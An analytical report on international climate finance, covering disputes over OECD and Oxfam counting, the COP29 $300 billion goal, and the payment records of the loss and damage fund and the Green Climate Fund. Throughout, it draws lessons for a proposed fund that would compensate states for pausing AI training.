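The ministry's officials tested the last point on the World Bank, which had reported $9.4 billion of climate lending for 2014. They searched project titles and summaries for words such as "drought" and "solar" and found $3.4 billion of projects that seemed relevant. On a narrow reading, the total was only $0.6 billion. The search would miss climate components that the titles and summaries didn't mention, so the true figure was probably higher than $3.4 billion. But the test is still a reason to doubt Oxfam's decision to accept the banks' climate figures without a discount.

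The officials then reduced the OECD's $62 billion in stages. They assumed twofold over-reporting, which left $31 billion. Converting this to grant equivalents left $5.2 billion, removing diverted aid left $3 billion, and allowing for projects that take five to seven years to pay out left less than $1 billion.

Some of these reductions are hard to defend. The first applies a rough test of one bank to every donor. The second implies that only 17% of the money was a gift, about half the share that the Center for Global Development later found for 2022, and the officials don't show how they calculated it. The last is a mistake, because slow projects reduce the yearly flow only while commitments are growing. If donors commit $3 billion every year and each project pays out over six years, by the sixth year they are paying for six sets of projects at once, and recipients get $3 billion a year.

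The Ministry of Finance also calls $2.2 billion the "only hard number" available and contrasts it with the OECD's average of $57 billion a year. The $2.2 billion is the total that 17 special climate funds had disbursed since they began. It excludes most bilateral and development bank money, so the two figures are not comparable.

A more original objection concerns who deserves credit for development bank loans. The OECD attributes most of them to developed countries, whose capital helps the banks earn top credit ratings and so borrow cheaply. The officials argue that the ratings depend more on borrowing countries, which repay reliably and repay the banks before other creditors. If so, developing countries themselves create part of the benefit they get from cheap loans. Oxfam uses the OECD's attribution shares, so this objection applies to its estimate too.

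The Guardian's *Paris climate talks* (2015) reports that Indian officials cited the document in Paris, despite its disclaimer that its views were not necessarily those of the government. Simon Buckle, who led the OECD's report, replied that the promise explicitly included both public and private money, and that it was "not for the OECD to determine" what counted. Buckle was right about the promise's wording, but nobody else had determined what counted either.

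The OECD's defence has changed little since. The OECD says its framework is consistent with the reporting rules countries adopted under the Paris Agreement. Those rules let donors report loans at face value and do not require them to report grant equivalents. Kowalzig and colleagues blame this on "heavy resistance" from developed countries. The OECD follows agreed rules for reporting climate finance, but countries never agreed how much of the reported finance should count towards the $100 billion.

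### Facts and definitions

Most of the difference between $137 billion and Oxfam's $32.5–44.5 billion comes from how climate finance is defined. More data could not settle whether to count private investment or whether to count loans in full. The UNFCCC Standing Committee on Finance observes that Oxfam's assumptions about sources and instruments do not match the goal's wording, which allows private money. But the Copenhagen Accord does not say how to value a loan, so neither side can claim that its method of counting loans is the correct one.

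How much of each project really concerns climate is a question of fact. Oxfam's range for bilateral grants in 2024 is $14.8–22.1 billion. That range involves no discount rate, so the whole $7 billion spread comes from uncertainty about climate relevance. Independent reviewers could reduce that uncertainty by reading project documents, and could do the same for the development banks, where it may be larger because so few people have checked.

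When donors first reported their own totals for the private finance they had mobilised, Oxfam and CARE found them significantly higher than the OECD's. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, but some of it could be double counting, which an audit of individual deals would reveal.

Disagreements about additionality are about both definitions and facts, because the baseline has to be chosen and nobody can observe what donors would otherwise have spent.

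Negotiators could prevent most of the definitional disputes over a pause fund by writing the unit of account, the discount rate and the aid baseline into the agreement. Donors would be most reluctant to accept this at the start, since vague terms let them keep a large promise with less money. But recipients would have the most leverage before they signed, while donors still needed them to join the pause.

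## The $300 billion target in the negotiating record and since

Negotiators spent three years on a successor to the $100 billion goal. Yet no official draft at COP29 in Baku contained a core figure until 22 November 2024, the last scheduled day. Two days later, the parties agreed on at least $300 billion a year by 2035.

### What developing countries asked for and what donors offered

Bansard, Eni-ibukun and colleagues (2024) record in *Summary of the 2024 Baku Climate Change Conference* that the Group of 77 and China wanted developed countries to provide or mobilise $1.3 trillion a year by 2030. About $600 billion of that was to be grants or concessional loans, according to Mongabay India's *COP29 ends with a $300 billion promise overshadowed by distrust and discontent* (2024).

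The bloc agreed on the total but not on how to divide it. The least developed countries wanted $220 billion a year for themselves, and small island states wanted $39 billion, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024). (The Bulletin prints "million" for both sums, evidently a slip.) Together these requests came to $259 billion, more than donors' first formal offer to all developing countries. States with claims on a pause fund could easily disagree in the same way, because a guaranteed minimum for one leaves less for the others.

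Developed countries would not name a sum until the parties had settled who would pay and what would count. The draft of Thursday 21 November had an "X" in place of the figure. Meanwhile, delegates heard rumours of $200–300 billion, and Bolivia's negotiator called $200 billion "a joke", according to Climate Home News' *What was decided at the COP29 climate summit in Baku?*

On Friday, a new draft proposed $250 billion, which the COP29 Presidency said reflected a submission from developed countries. The African Group called it "totally unacceptable". On Saturday, the figure rose to $300 billion. The least developed countries and the island states temporarily walked out, and the Group of 77 countered with $500 billion. A Panamanian negotiator complained that donors had not engaged with the counter-proposal, according to Down To Earth's *COP29 Coverage*.

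The final $300 billion was the donors' last offer. Donors had raised their offer by $50 billion, while developing countries had lowered their original demand for public money by about $100 billion. *COP29* (Chandrasekhar, Dunne and colleagues, 2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the United States, Britain and the island states privately agreed on a new draft. The parties adopted the decision early on Sunday.

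### The wording

In paragraph 8 of the UNFCCC's *New collective quantified goal on climate finance* (2024), the parties set a goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, "with developed country Parties taking the lead". The money can be public or private. In paragraph 7, they only call on "all actors" to work towards $1.3 trillion a year from all sources.

Developing countries had wanted $1.3 trillion a year from developed countries by 2030. They instead got an appeal to everyone to raise that amount by 2035. NRDC's *International Climate Finance Goals Tracker* treats the $300 billion as part of the $1.3 trillion, which leaves about $1 trillion a year that no group of countries has agreed to lead on raising.

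The $1.3 trillion is close to what an independent expert group thinks developing countries other than China will need from abroad by 2035. The promise-to-need ratio of the $300 billion target is 0.23 on that estimate. The decision also cites $455–584 billion a year, the needs developing countries have costed in their climate plans up to 2030. That range would give a ratio of 0.51 to 0.66, but it excludes needs governments have not yet costed.

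"Taking the lead" comes from Article 9.3 of the Paris Agreement, which says developed countries "should" take the lead in mobilising climate finance. The parties were fighting over this clause and Article 9.1, under which developed countries "shall provide" finance. *Weak finance mobilisation goal of USD 300 billion per year by 2035* (Bomzan and Raman, 2024), which is sympathetic to developing countries, reports that the United States relied on Article 9.3 and considered the effort voluntary. The decision cites Article 9 as a whole, so each side can keep its own interpretation.

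The parties did not settle the accounting disputes left over from the $100 billion goal either. In Baku, developing countries asked for a common definition of climate finance, and developed countries opposed it. They also disagreed about whether donors had met the old goal in 2022, with one side citing the OECD and the other Oxfam. The parties merely "noted" the official progress report.

### The objections

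The climate convention's members decide by consensus because they have never agreed on a voting rule. But the conference president, Mukhtar Babayev, gavelled through the finance decision before India could speak. Chandni Raina, India's negotiator, said India had asked in advance to make a statement and that the adoption "has been stage-managed", according to Eco-Business' *Climate talks avoid collapse with last-hour US$300 billion deal*. Nigeria called the sum an "insult", and Bolivia also rejected the decision. The decision stood, and Babayev promised to note the objections in the official report.

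Joanna Depledge, a specialist in the climate negotiations at Cambridge, told Chandrasekhar and colleagues that the presidency would have known that only India and Nigeria objected, and decided that two countries were too few to block the $300 billion target. A pause fund could not override objections in this way. India had little to gain by leaving the climate talks over the decision, but a state with its own AI developers could respond to an inadequate offer by continuing to train models.

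India's most specific complaint was about paragraph 8(c), which allows parties to count all climate finance from multilateral development banks towards the target. India owns shares in these banks, and thought the paragraph would make it a major contributor. Bomzan and Raman report that India said it would join the consensus only if the paragraph was deleted, and that officials from the EU, the United States and the United Arab Emirates pressed India to accept the text unchanged.

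### Why the tripling is smaller than it looks

The parties did not adjust the $300 billion for inflation. If prices rise at a rate *i* each year, the value of the target in 2024 dollars is

300 ÷ (1 + *i*)^11

because 2035 is eleven years after 2024. At 3% inflation, this comes to $217 billion. That is the rate Gabbatiss (2024) uses in *Why the $300bn climate-finance goal is even less ambitious than it seems*. Donors would have had to promise about $415 billion to deliver $300 billion at 2024 prices.

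The Guardian used a rate of 2.4%, the US average over the previous 15 years, while the campaign group Power Shift Africa assumed 5%. Fadhel Kaboub, an economist cited by Bomzan and Raman, considers 5% very conservative, but it is about twice the US average.

The $100 billion goal has lost value too. It would have been roughly $139–150 billion in 2024 prices, so at 3% annual inflation the new target is worth about one and a half times the old one. Cuba's delegate suggested in Baku that the new target was worth less than the old one, which would require inflation to average about 7% a year until 2035.

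The new target also changes how parties count development bank money. Only developed countries' share of the banks' finance counted towards the old goal ($50.5 billion of $71.3 billion in 2024), but all of it can count towards the new target. Applying the new rule to 2024 raises that year's total from $136.7 billion to $157.5 billion with no extra spending. The full figure is higher still, because private investment linked to the extra bank money can also count.

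The table compares the target with the $157.5 billion.

| Yearly inflation to 2035 | $300 billion in 2024 dollars | Real increase on 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | $231 billion | 47% |
| 3% | $217 billion | 38% |
| 5% | $175 billion | 11% |

At 3% inflation, donors can meet a target they presented as a tripling by raising climate finance 38% in real terms over eleven years, or just under 3% a year.

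Developed countries had already planned much of that increase. Gabbatiss cites an analysis in which NRDC and three other research groups found that existing commitments would bring these countries' climate finance to $197 billion by 2030. This consisted of $50 billion in bilateral finance, $84 billion from development banks, $5 billion from climate funds and $58 billion of mobilised private finance. On the same path, the total would reach about $250 billion in 2035, which was the donors' opening offer in the first draft.

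Developing countries' share of the banks' finance, with the private investment linked to it, would add another $56 billion by 2030, more than the $50 billion that donors added on the last Saturday of the talks. Michai Robertson, who negotiated for the island states, called counting this money an "accounting trick" because developing countries were already providing it. The Center for Global Development welcomed contributions from developing countries but similarly argued that, unless these countries set their own target, whatever they give makes it easier for developed countries to reach the $300 billion.

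Finally, the parties assigned no country a share and set no minimum for public money. If one donor leaves, the others do not have to replace its contribution. Wuppertal Institut's *COP30 Report* notes that it will be difficult to hold developed countries to their share of the $300 billion. Without assigned shares, this would be difficult even if their budgets were healthy.

### The case for the sum

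Defenders of the $300 billion target argue that it was close to the most donors could deliver. Joe Thwaites of NRDC told Gabbatiss that the development banks were growing but that bilateral finance was "politically very stuck". Several European governments had already cut their aid budgets. Donald Trump had won the US presidential election days before the conference, so the outgoing American negotiators could not credibly offer more. According to Climate Focus (2024), the EU stressed the importance of reaching any deal in those circumstances.

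A target larger than $300 billion might also have done harm. Before the conference, the Center for Global Development warned that a target above $400 billion, without new money from national budgets, would mean major cuts to other development finance. It had also called $200 billion a "no-ambition" target.

The EU also argued that the list of donors, which dates from the early 1990s, had become unfair. Its climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, wanted everyone with the means to contribute, according to Fortune (2024). The argument is reasonable in China's case, since China announced in Baku that it had provided and mobilised more than $24.5 billion for climate projects in developing countries since 2017. But a longer list would not have justified a low total, because more contributors should have been able to promise more.

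I find the argument about budgets more convincing — 

aid has fallen sharply since Baku, as the defenders feared. Thwaites concluded afterwards that $300 billion was "eminently achievable" with "little to no additional budgetary effort". That supports the defenders on realism, but it also means that donors promised little they weren't already planning to do.

### Aid cuts and the American withdrawal

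Under President Trump, the United States has withdrawn from international climate efforts and cancelled its future pledges to the Green Climate Fund. It provided about 10% of developed countries' climate finance in 2022, according to Dawn's *Rich nations struggle to meet $300bn pledged at COP29 summit last year* (2025). Bomzan and Raman's sources said the wording of the $300 billion target largely followed American text. If so, the other parties accepted weaker terms to suit a donor they expected to leave.

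This is a serious warning for a pause fund, because the United States would be an obvious source of money and a five-year pause would run through at least one presidential election.

Total aid fell by 23.3% in 2025, the largest one-year drop on record, according to NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026). The United States accounted for 70% of the fall, so other donors' cuts reduced the total by about 7%. NRDC expects a further decline of 6.9% in 2026, which would leave aid about 29% below its 2024 level. If bilateral climate finance also fell by 29%, it would drop from $43.9 billion to about $31 billion. Many governments have tried to protect climate projects from the cuts, so the actual fall may be smaller.

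The development banks have done better. They have promised $120 billion a year by 2030 for low- and middle-income countries. They reached $103 billion in 2025, so their financing needs to grow by only about 3% a year to meet that target. The main risk is political. In June 2026, under American pressure, the World Bank dropped its target of devoting 45% of its financing to projects with climate benefits. Other shareholders, including more than 100 developing and emerging economies, saved its climate action plan and the separate targets for its main lending arms.

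If development banks keep growing, donors could come close to $300 billion while their own climate finance budgets shrink. A pause fund could not rely on these banks in the same way, because they mostly make loans.

### Belém and Antalya

At COP30 in Belém in 2025, the least developed countries asked for at least $120 billion a year in grants for adaptation by 2030. The parties instead called for tripling adaptation finance by 2035, without setting a clear baseline. NRDC suggests using the earlier promise to double adaptation finance as the baseline, which would make the target about $120 billion. Tripling the 2024 level would give $104 billion.

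The new target to triple adaptation finance is also less strict than the earlier promise to double it. The doubling promise covered only public money from developed countries, according to Carbon Brief's *Why COP30's tripling adaptation finance target is less ambitious than it seems*. Private investment and all development bank finance can count towards the tripling. Because adaptation finance is part of the $300 billion, donors can meet the new target by moving money from mitigation to adaptation.

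António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said at COP31 that even tripled adaptation finance would meet less than a third of the need, according to Global Issues' *COP31* (2026). The Baku decision puts adaptation needs at $215–387 billion a year up to 2030, and the tripled finance of $120 billion would cover 31–56% of that. His statement therefore fits only the top of the range, although the need may well be greater by 2035.

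COP31, in Antalya, ended on 22 November 2026 without an overall pact. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the hosts' proposal, which lacked clear references to scaling up climate finance or curbing fossil fuels. The parties also failed to decide on a proposed $120 billion adaptation target, but they adopted many smaller items. The $300 billion target remains in force.

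### The missing pledges

Donors have usually supported the collective goals with multi-year national pledges, most of which expired in 2025. On 11 November 2026, Gabbatiss reported that the pledges now in place come to $11.7 billion a year in public money for the next few years, down more than 70% from around $40 billion.

Later in the same analysis, the figures appear as £42 billion and £11.8 billion, but the pound signs are almost certainly a mistake. The data come from a tracker run by NRDC and the think tank E3G, and the tracker converts pledges in other currencies to US dollars (Hartzell, *Climate Finance Commitments Tracker*). Gabbatiss also gives bilateral finance for 2024 as "£43.9bn", but the OECD reports that figure in dollars. Gabbatiss calculated the yearly averages from the tracker's data.

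Most of the fall reflects pledges that donors have not made. Gabbatiss counts only five countries with new multi-year pledges, and Britain is the one major donor among them. Germany, France and Japan have yet to announce plans, and nobody expects any from the United States. If Germany announced a large pledge, the $11.7 billion would rise sharply, even if Germany had always intended to spend the money.

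NRDC had counted seven new pledges by mid-2026, all of them increases. The difference may be one of scope, since the tracker also covers countries that contribute voluntarily. NRDC's finding is harder to reconcile with another Carbon Brief analysis, which Gabbatiss links to, that describes Britain as halving its climate finance. The two groups may be using different baselines for Britain.

The lack of new pledges is still a bad sign, because donors' earlier pledges were a fairly good guide to what they spent. They had promised about $42 billion a year, and bilateral finance reached $43.9 billion in 2024, although some countries missed their own targets and others exceeded them. General statements of support are a poor substitute for pledges. In the *Open letter on climate finance* (White and Flasbarth, 2025), British and German ministers committed their countries to being among those "taking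 the lead" on the $300 billion, but a year later Germany still had no new pledge.

Developed countries must report their projected public finance to the UN by the end of 2026, which should show whether the large donors have plans they haven't announced. The first official progress report on the $300 billion target is not due until 2028, so nobody can calculate a delivery ratio for it before then.

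Even after 2028, it will be hard to say that donors are behind, because the parties set a sum for 2035 and a review in 2030 but no yearly path between them. A steady rise from $157.5 billion in 2024 to the target would require about $13 billion more each year, but a donor could contribute little until 2034 without breaking any term of the decision. A pause fund would need a sum for each year, because states would bear the cost from the day they stopped training.

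## Payment records of the loss and damage fund and the Green Climate Fund

By late November 2026, the loss and damage fund had not paid any country, three years after donors first pledged money to it. The Green Climate Fund, an older and much larger fund under the UN climate convention, has a better record. Donors have paid about 95% of what they promised in its first two funding rounds, even when the total promised includes $1 billion that the United States later cancelled.

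Ledgers for both funds list how much each donor has pledged, signed and paid in. They are better evidence of whether donors pay what they pledge than the totals for the $100 billion goal, because the amount paid into a fund doesn't depend on how climate finance is defined.

### From an insurance pool to a voluntary fund

In 1991, during negotiations on the climate convention, Vanuatu, on behalf of small island states, proposed an international insurance pool. Industrialised countries would have had to contribute according to their income and emissions, and low-lying countries could have claimed for losses from rising seas. Governments left the pool out of the convention, which does not explicitly cover loss and damage.

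For the next three decades, developed countries resisted paying for such losses. The Paris Agreement has a separate article on loss and damage, but developed countries kept the subject out of the article on finance, according to Climate Funds Update. The parties did not agree to create a fund until 2022, and they adopted its rules in Dubai a year later.

Donors secured two conditions in Dubai. The decision makes contributions voluntary, so each donor can choose its own sum, and it repeats an earlier understanding that the arrangements "do not involve liability or compensation". Rich countries produced a large share of past emissions, so they probably feared that accepting liability would expose them to claims with no obvious upper limit. Developing countries argued that polluters should pay. According to Down To Earth's *Global loss and damage fund may dry up by 2027*, more than 200 organisations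 now say that the International Court of Justice has confirmed a legal duty to provide the money.

Developing countries also wanted the fund to be able to commit at least $100 billion a year. Developed countries replied that its size was outside the negotiators' mandate, and the final rules set no size. The Green Climate Fund's 2011 rules are firmer. Under them, that fund "will receive financial inputs from developed country Parties".

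A pause fund would face a milder version of the legal problem. A donor that compensates a state for halting AI training isn't admitting a past wrong, so it might accept the word "compensation" more easily. But if the fund promised to cover lost economic growth, donors would have the same reason to fear an open-ended bill.

### How far the money has got

The table gives the loss and damage fund's totals in millions of dollars. The 2023 and February 2026 figures come from Climate Funds Update, and the April 2026 figures come from Down To Earth. The July 2025 figures come from a statement by developing-country board members in Scoop's *Developing Countries Decry "Problematic" Loss And Damage Finance Gap*. The July 2026 figure for money received comes from Palmuu (2026), *Loss & Damage Fund*.

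| Date | Pledged | Paid in | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 (COP28) | 661 | None yet | – |
| July 2025 | 789 | 348 | 44% |
| February 2026 | 819 | 449 | 55% |
| April 2026 | 822 | 448 | 55% |
| July 2026 | 822 | 474 | 58% |

The small drop between February and April 2026 probably reflects a difference in counting. Climate Funds Update includes $10 million that Japan gave directly to the fund's interim secretariat rather than through the trust fund. The July 2026 figure is the money available to the fund, which is a slightly different measure. The pledge total for July is the April total, which had not changed by October.

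Some of the early delay was unavoidable because donors could not pay into the trust fund until its board approved the legal documents in September 2024. By February 2026, they had pledged $819 million, signed agreements for $601 million and paid in $449 million.

By then, 13 of the 19 donors that pledged in Dubai had paid in full, including the United States, which had pledged only $17.5 million. Four donors accounted for almost 80% of the $370 million outstanding: Italy ($118 million), the United Arab Emirates ($85 million), France ($59 million) and the European Union ($29 million). The Emirates had signed for its full pledge but was paying in instalments. Italy and the EU had signed nothing. In July 2025, neither had given a payment date, according to e-mc2.gr's *Wealthy nations accused of delaying loss and damage fund with slow payments*.

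Palmuu reports that by 7 July 2026 donors still owed $128 million under signed agreements and had not yet signed agreements for another $197 million. The fund expected to receive about $48 million in 2026, $55 million in 2027 and $26 million in 2028. These payments add up to almost exactly the signed amount, so the fund apparently has no date for the unsigned $197 million. It expected the last of the signed money in 2028, five years after the Dubai summit.

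New pledges also fell from $112 million in 2024 to $32 million in 2025. Board members from developed countries rejected a proposal for a pledging event in 2026.

### Requests for money

The loss and damage fund opened a start-up programme in December 2025 with $250 million for grants. Each request can be for $5–20 million, and at least half of the money must go to small island states and the least developed countries, according to the UNFCCC.

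Ten countries had submitted requests by the board's April 2026 meeting (Loss and Damage Collaboration, *From plans to action*, 2026). By the end of June there were 176 requests worth $2.8 billion, about eleven times the $250 million budget. In July, the board raised the budget to $342 million, which would pay for about 21 requests at the average of $15.9 million each.

Hong (2026) reports in *Loss and Damage Fund Board Meeting Reveals Friction Over World Bank Role* that the fund's board did not consider its first grants in July, although the secretariat had finished processing requests worth a total of $77 million from Jamaica, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Haiti. The board asked instead for a varied "starter package" and moved its next meeting from October to 15–18 December 2026. Members from developed countries had wanted to wait until the meeting after that.

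The fund had $474 million available, so a shortage of cash cannot have directly caused the delay, but it may have done so indirectly. The money will cover only one request in eight, so approving the first four to arrive penalises countries that took longer to apply. Ruleta Camacho-Thomas, the board member from Antigua and Barbuda, said the lack of funds made it difficult to choose between requests.

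Disputes with the World Bank have slowed the fund too. The Bank holds the fund's money and hosts its secretariat, an arrangement that developed countries had argued would get the fund running sooner. Under the fund's agreement with the Bank, the board must show, through a process that satisfies the Bank, that any organisation receiving money meets standards equivalent to those of development banks. Hong's unnamed sources say the Bank considers the board's process inadequate.

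A pause fund could avoid some of this by paying governments by formula, without asking for project proposals. It would still need a trustee, a legal agreement and payment rules, which took the loss and damage fund more than two years to set up. Negotiators would have to finish that work before the pause began.

### When the money could run out

The fund's co-chairs warned in a 2026 paper that it risked exhausting its capital by the end of 2027. Palmuu's figures may explain the warning. After earlier commitments, the board had $196.5 million left to allocate on 7 July. It then committed another $100 million (the extra $92 million for grants and $8 million for fees), which left $96.5 million. (Palmuu writes "less than a million", which is evidently a slip.) The board later set aside $21.6 million for Nepal, which would reduce the remainder to about $75 million before any new payments from donors.

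The board limits new grants to its "commitment authority", roughly the money it has received minus the money it has already promised. This keeps it from promising money that never arrives, but recipients have to wait when donors pay late. If donors pledged $500 million to a pause fund in five equal yearly payments, the same rule would let the fund guarantee only $100 million of compensation when the pause starts. A state would have to stop training in return for one secure payment and four that depend on donors' future budgets.

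### How large the need is

Estimates of the need for loss and damage money run to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Climate Funds Update cites Richards and colleagues (2023) for a current need of around $400 billion a year, rising to as much as $670 billion by 2030, and also for a range of $447–894 billion. The fund's developing-country board members used $395 billion as the figure for economic damage in 2025. The Loss and Damage Collaboration, which campaigns on the issue, estimated $724 billion a year until 2030.

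The 200 organisations want the fund to raise at least $50 billion a year from 2027 and $400 billion a year by 2035. Down To Earth says that the money paid so far is less than 0.1% of $400 billion. The correct figure is 0.11%, but this compares all payments since the fund began with a single year's need. The fund plans to ask donors for money every four years. Spread over four years, the $822 million pledged is about $206 million a year, a promise-to-need ratio of 0.0005 against the $400 billion target.

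That ratio probably overstates how far donors fell short, since nobody expected the first pledges to pay for all climate damage in developing countries. The $2.8 billion in requests is a more modest benchmark. If donors paid everything they still owe, the fund would have received about $800 million, or 29% of the amount requested. But the $20 million cap on each request keeps the total well below what countries would otherwise ask for.

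### Nepal

On 26 August 2026, an avalanche of ice and rock set off floods in central Nepal that killed more than 1,400 people and left over 5,000 missing. Five days later, Nepal's finance and environment ministers wrote to the loss and damage fund, according to Awale's *Not the best climate for climate finance*.

The board held its first extraordinary meeting on 22 October, eight weeks after the flood, and provisionally set aside $20 million for Nepal's recovery and $1.6 million for administrative costs. The $20 million is the most a country can request in one application. The board has not yet approved the grant; Nepal must submit a detailed proposal, and there is no firm date for a decision, according to The New Indian Express' *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide $20 million aid for Nepal* (2026).

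Nepal had received no money from the fund by late November. The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal’s historic loss and damage allocation falls short of its needs* (2026) reported on 27 October that the fund had not yet paid money to any country. On 17 November, the $20 million was still a promise, according to The New Indian Express' *At COP31, Nepal pushes for billions to help disaster survivors* (2026). The decision adopted at the end of COP31 also describes the money as provisionally set aside.

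An earlier report, *Nepal secures $20 million from Loss and Damage Fund* (Giri, 2026), seems to contradict this. It said in September that the fund had approved a separate $20 million in response to proposals Nepal made before the flood. But the board had postponed its first approvals until December, and it first set aside money for a country in October. Perhaps one of Nepal's requests had passed a stage of review and officials mistook this for approval.

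News reports of the same decision also differ on how much of Nepal's need the money would cover. *FRLD Responds to Nepal Floods* (2026), a campaign release from Fill The Fund, puts the cost of recovery at $4.71 billion, and $20 million is 0.42% of that. The full $21.6 million is 0.46% of a rounded $4.7 billion, which The Kathmandu Post reports as "less than 0.5 percent". The New Indian Express uses the same phrase for $20 million out of a government estimate of $4.78 billion, which is also 0.42%. Awale rounds to 0.4%.

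Donors worried that the decision would bind them later. Jan Dusík, the EU's board member, said it was "not a precedent" but could provide lessons. Ali Tauqeer Sheikh of Pakistan objected to the EU setting limits on what the board could learn. The argument continued at COP31, where several developing countries wanted the parties to request a way to pay quickly after disasters. *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026) reports that the EU called this "micro-managing" the board. The final text does not mention rapid payment, and the parties also removed a reference to the importance of adequate and predictable resources.

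Nepal also faced disputes over what caused the floods. Awale reports that sceptics blamed geology and recent building along the river, while Manjeet Dhakal, an adviser to the least developed countries, pointed to research linking the floods to warming. A state that sought compensation from a pause fund for forgone growth would face a harder dispute, because growth that never happened can't be inspected the way Nepal's ruined bridges can.

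### The Green Climate Fund's three rounds

The Green Climate Fund pays for mitigation and adaptation. Donors pledge to it in rounds, with pledging conferences in 2014, 2019 and 2023. The table gives the totals in billions of dollars as of 31 July 2026, from the fund's *Status of Pledges and Contributions (Initial Resource Mobilization)* (2026) and its companion ledgers for the later rounds. The last column adds the cancelled US pledges back to the sum announced.

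| Round | Announced | Signed | Paid in | Share paid | Share paid, with cancelled US pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 9.32 | 9.31 | 9.31 | 100% | 90% |
| 2019 | 9.87 | 9.87 | 9.85 | 100% | 100% |
| 2023 | 10.50 | 10.01 | 5.52 | 53% | 41% |

Apart from the United States, donors have paid nearly everything they pledged to the Green Climate Fund in 2014 and 2019. The only shortfall in the 2019 round is about $23 million that Italy has not paid. Italy had also paid none of its €300 million pledge from 2023, so its unsigned pledge to the loss and damage fund is consistent with its record at the Green Climate Fund.

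Donors normally pay over several years, so the low share for the 2023 round does not mean that they are behind. Germany, for example, had paid exactly half of its €2 billion.

"Paid in" includes promissory notes, which are written promises to pay on request. The loss and damage fund counts them too, and held $26.7 million of them in July. The World Bank's representative told the fund's board that the notes were legally binding and as good as cash. Richard Sherman, the South African member, still warned against "spending what we actually don't have".

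The dollar totals use the exchange rates at the time of each pledging conference. Japan's 2014 pledge of ¥154 billion appears as $1.5 billion, but would be worth $978 million at July 2026 rates. The fund's gain or loss on the pledge depends on when it converted the yen. A pause fund that promised recipients dollars but collected euros and yen would carry the same exchange-rate risk.

### How governments cancel pledges

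The United States pledged $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund in 2014, and the Obama administration paid $1 billion of it before leaving office. President Trump stopped the payments. The Biden administration paid another $1 billion in 2023, nine years after the original pledge. It pledged a further $3 billion that December but paid none of it. In 2025, Trump cancelled the $4 billion still outstanding. The United States has paid $2 billion of the $6 billion it pledged.

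The fund's current ledger shows none of this. It lists the United States only in the 2014 round, with $2 billion pledged and $2 billion paid, so anyone relying on the ledger alone would conclude that the country had kept its promise in full. To measure delivery fairly, a pause fund would need to keep original pledges on record even after donors cancelled them.

A change of government can have this effect because the government that announces a pledge rarely controls all the money for it. In most democracies, the legislature approves spending one year at a time. A new government can leave the contribution out of its budget, or decline to transfer money that the legislature has approved. Some signed agreements explicitly allow for this. The Green Climate Fund marks pledges from Canada, Denmark, Finland and Norway in the 2023 round as subject to parliamentary approval. A fund can do little in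 practice to make a government pay.

Donors can also cut a signed pledge without a change of government. Palmuu reports that Britain halved its pledge to the Green Climate Fund earlier in 2026. Tetet Lauron, who spoke for women's groups at the loss and damage fund's July meeting, said a donor had broken its signed agreement. She evidently meant Britain. The ledger for 31 July still lists Britain's full £1.62 billion as signed, with $655 million paid. Halving the pledge would reduce the signed total for the 2023 round from $10.0 billion to about $9.0 billion.

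For a pause fund, a signed agreement is better evidence that a donor will pay than a speech is, but only money already in the fund is reasonably safe from cuts in the next budget. The United States paid its small pledge to the loss and damage fund in full, and Trump's withdrawal did not reverse that payment. Donors could pay several years' compensation into a pause fund before a pause began, though they would have to raise the money much sooner.

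### Money outside the ledgers

The two funds handle only a small part of climate finance. The Green Climate Fund accounts for nearly half of what the main multilateral climate funds approved between 2008 and 2025, according to Climate Funds Update (2026). The Green Climate Fund's *GCF financing tops USD 3 billion for consecutive record year* (2026) reports that it approved more than $3 billion in 2026, its second record year in a row. That is about 2% of the $136.7 billion in climate finance that the OECD counted for 2024. A donor could give little to either fund and still spend heavily through its own aid agency.

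Countries can also get help with climate damage from other sources. In March 2026, before the August flood, Nepal accepted $24.3 million from the Green Climate Fund to reduce the risk of glacial floods, according to Nepal News' *Cabinet decisions* (2026). That is more than the loss and damage fund has set aside for Nepal. During the negotiations over the loss and damage fund, developed countries argued that existing institutions already did much of this work and that the new fund should only fill gaps. The argument has some merit, since the fund's accounts leave out disaster relief and reconstruction loans. But Nepal's Green Climate Fund grant was for preventing floods, and could not replace the homes and power plants that the August flood destroyed.

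Like the OECD's accounts, the two funds' ledgers do not show whether a donor's payment was additional to its other aid.

The Green Climate Fund has begun collecting pledges for its next round. Solomon Islands made the first pledge at COP31 on 12 November 2026, according to the Green Climate Fund (2026).

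## Statistical, survey and laboratory studies of why donors pay or do not

The richest donors, and those that already give a lot of aid, tend to pay the most climate finance per head. Countries with large total emissions tend to pay less per head. The United States accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between what individual donors paid in 2023 and one estimate of their fair shares. Surveys find that most voters in rich countries would support paying more, but few give the subject much thought.

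### The incentive to let others pay

The Copenhagen Accord gave no country a share of the $100 billion, so each donor could gain if the others met the goal. Suppose five equally rich donors jointly promise $100 billion a year, and each decides whether to pay $20 billion. Every dollar paid gives each donor 40 cents of benefit, through lower emissions and a climate agreement that lasts. The table shows a donor's benefit minus its payment, in billions of dollars.

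| Number of donors that pay | Result for a donor that pays | Result for a donor that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +20 | – |
| 4 | +12 | +32 |
| 3 | +4 | +24 |
| 2 | −4 | +16 |
| 1 | −12 | +8 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

Each dollar paid brings the group $2, so the five donors do best as a group if everyone pays. But a donor that pays $20 billion gets back only $8 billion of it, so it is $12 billion better off keeping the money, whatever the others do. If all five reason this way, nobody pays.

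Assigned shares would make free riding easier to spot, though they would not remove the incentive for it. Suppose a group of donors pledges $100 billion without assigning shares, and one donor has half of the group's income and 30% of its population. That donor can say it owes $30 billion while the others say it owes $50 billion. If every donor picks the measure that gives it the smallest share, their payments could add up to far less than $100 billion without any of them admitting to a shortfall.

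The incentives might be better in a pause fund, because a state could refuse to join unless it received the full sum. Suppose each of five donors gains $40 billion if the fund reaches $100 billion and nothing if it falls short. Once four have paid $20 billion each, the fifth should pay too. But a donor that expects the others to fall short should pay nothing, and each donor can still hold out, hoping the others will cover its share.

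### Which donors pay less than a fair share

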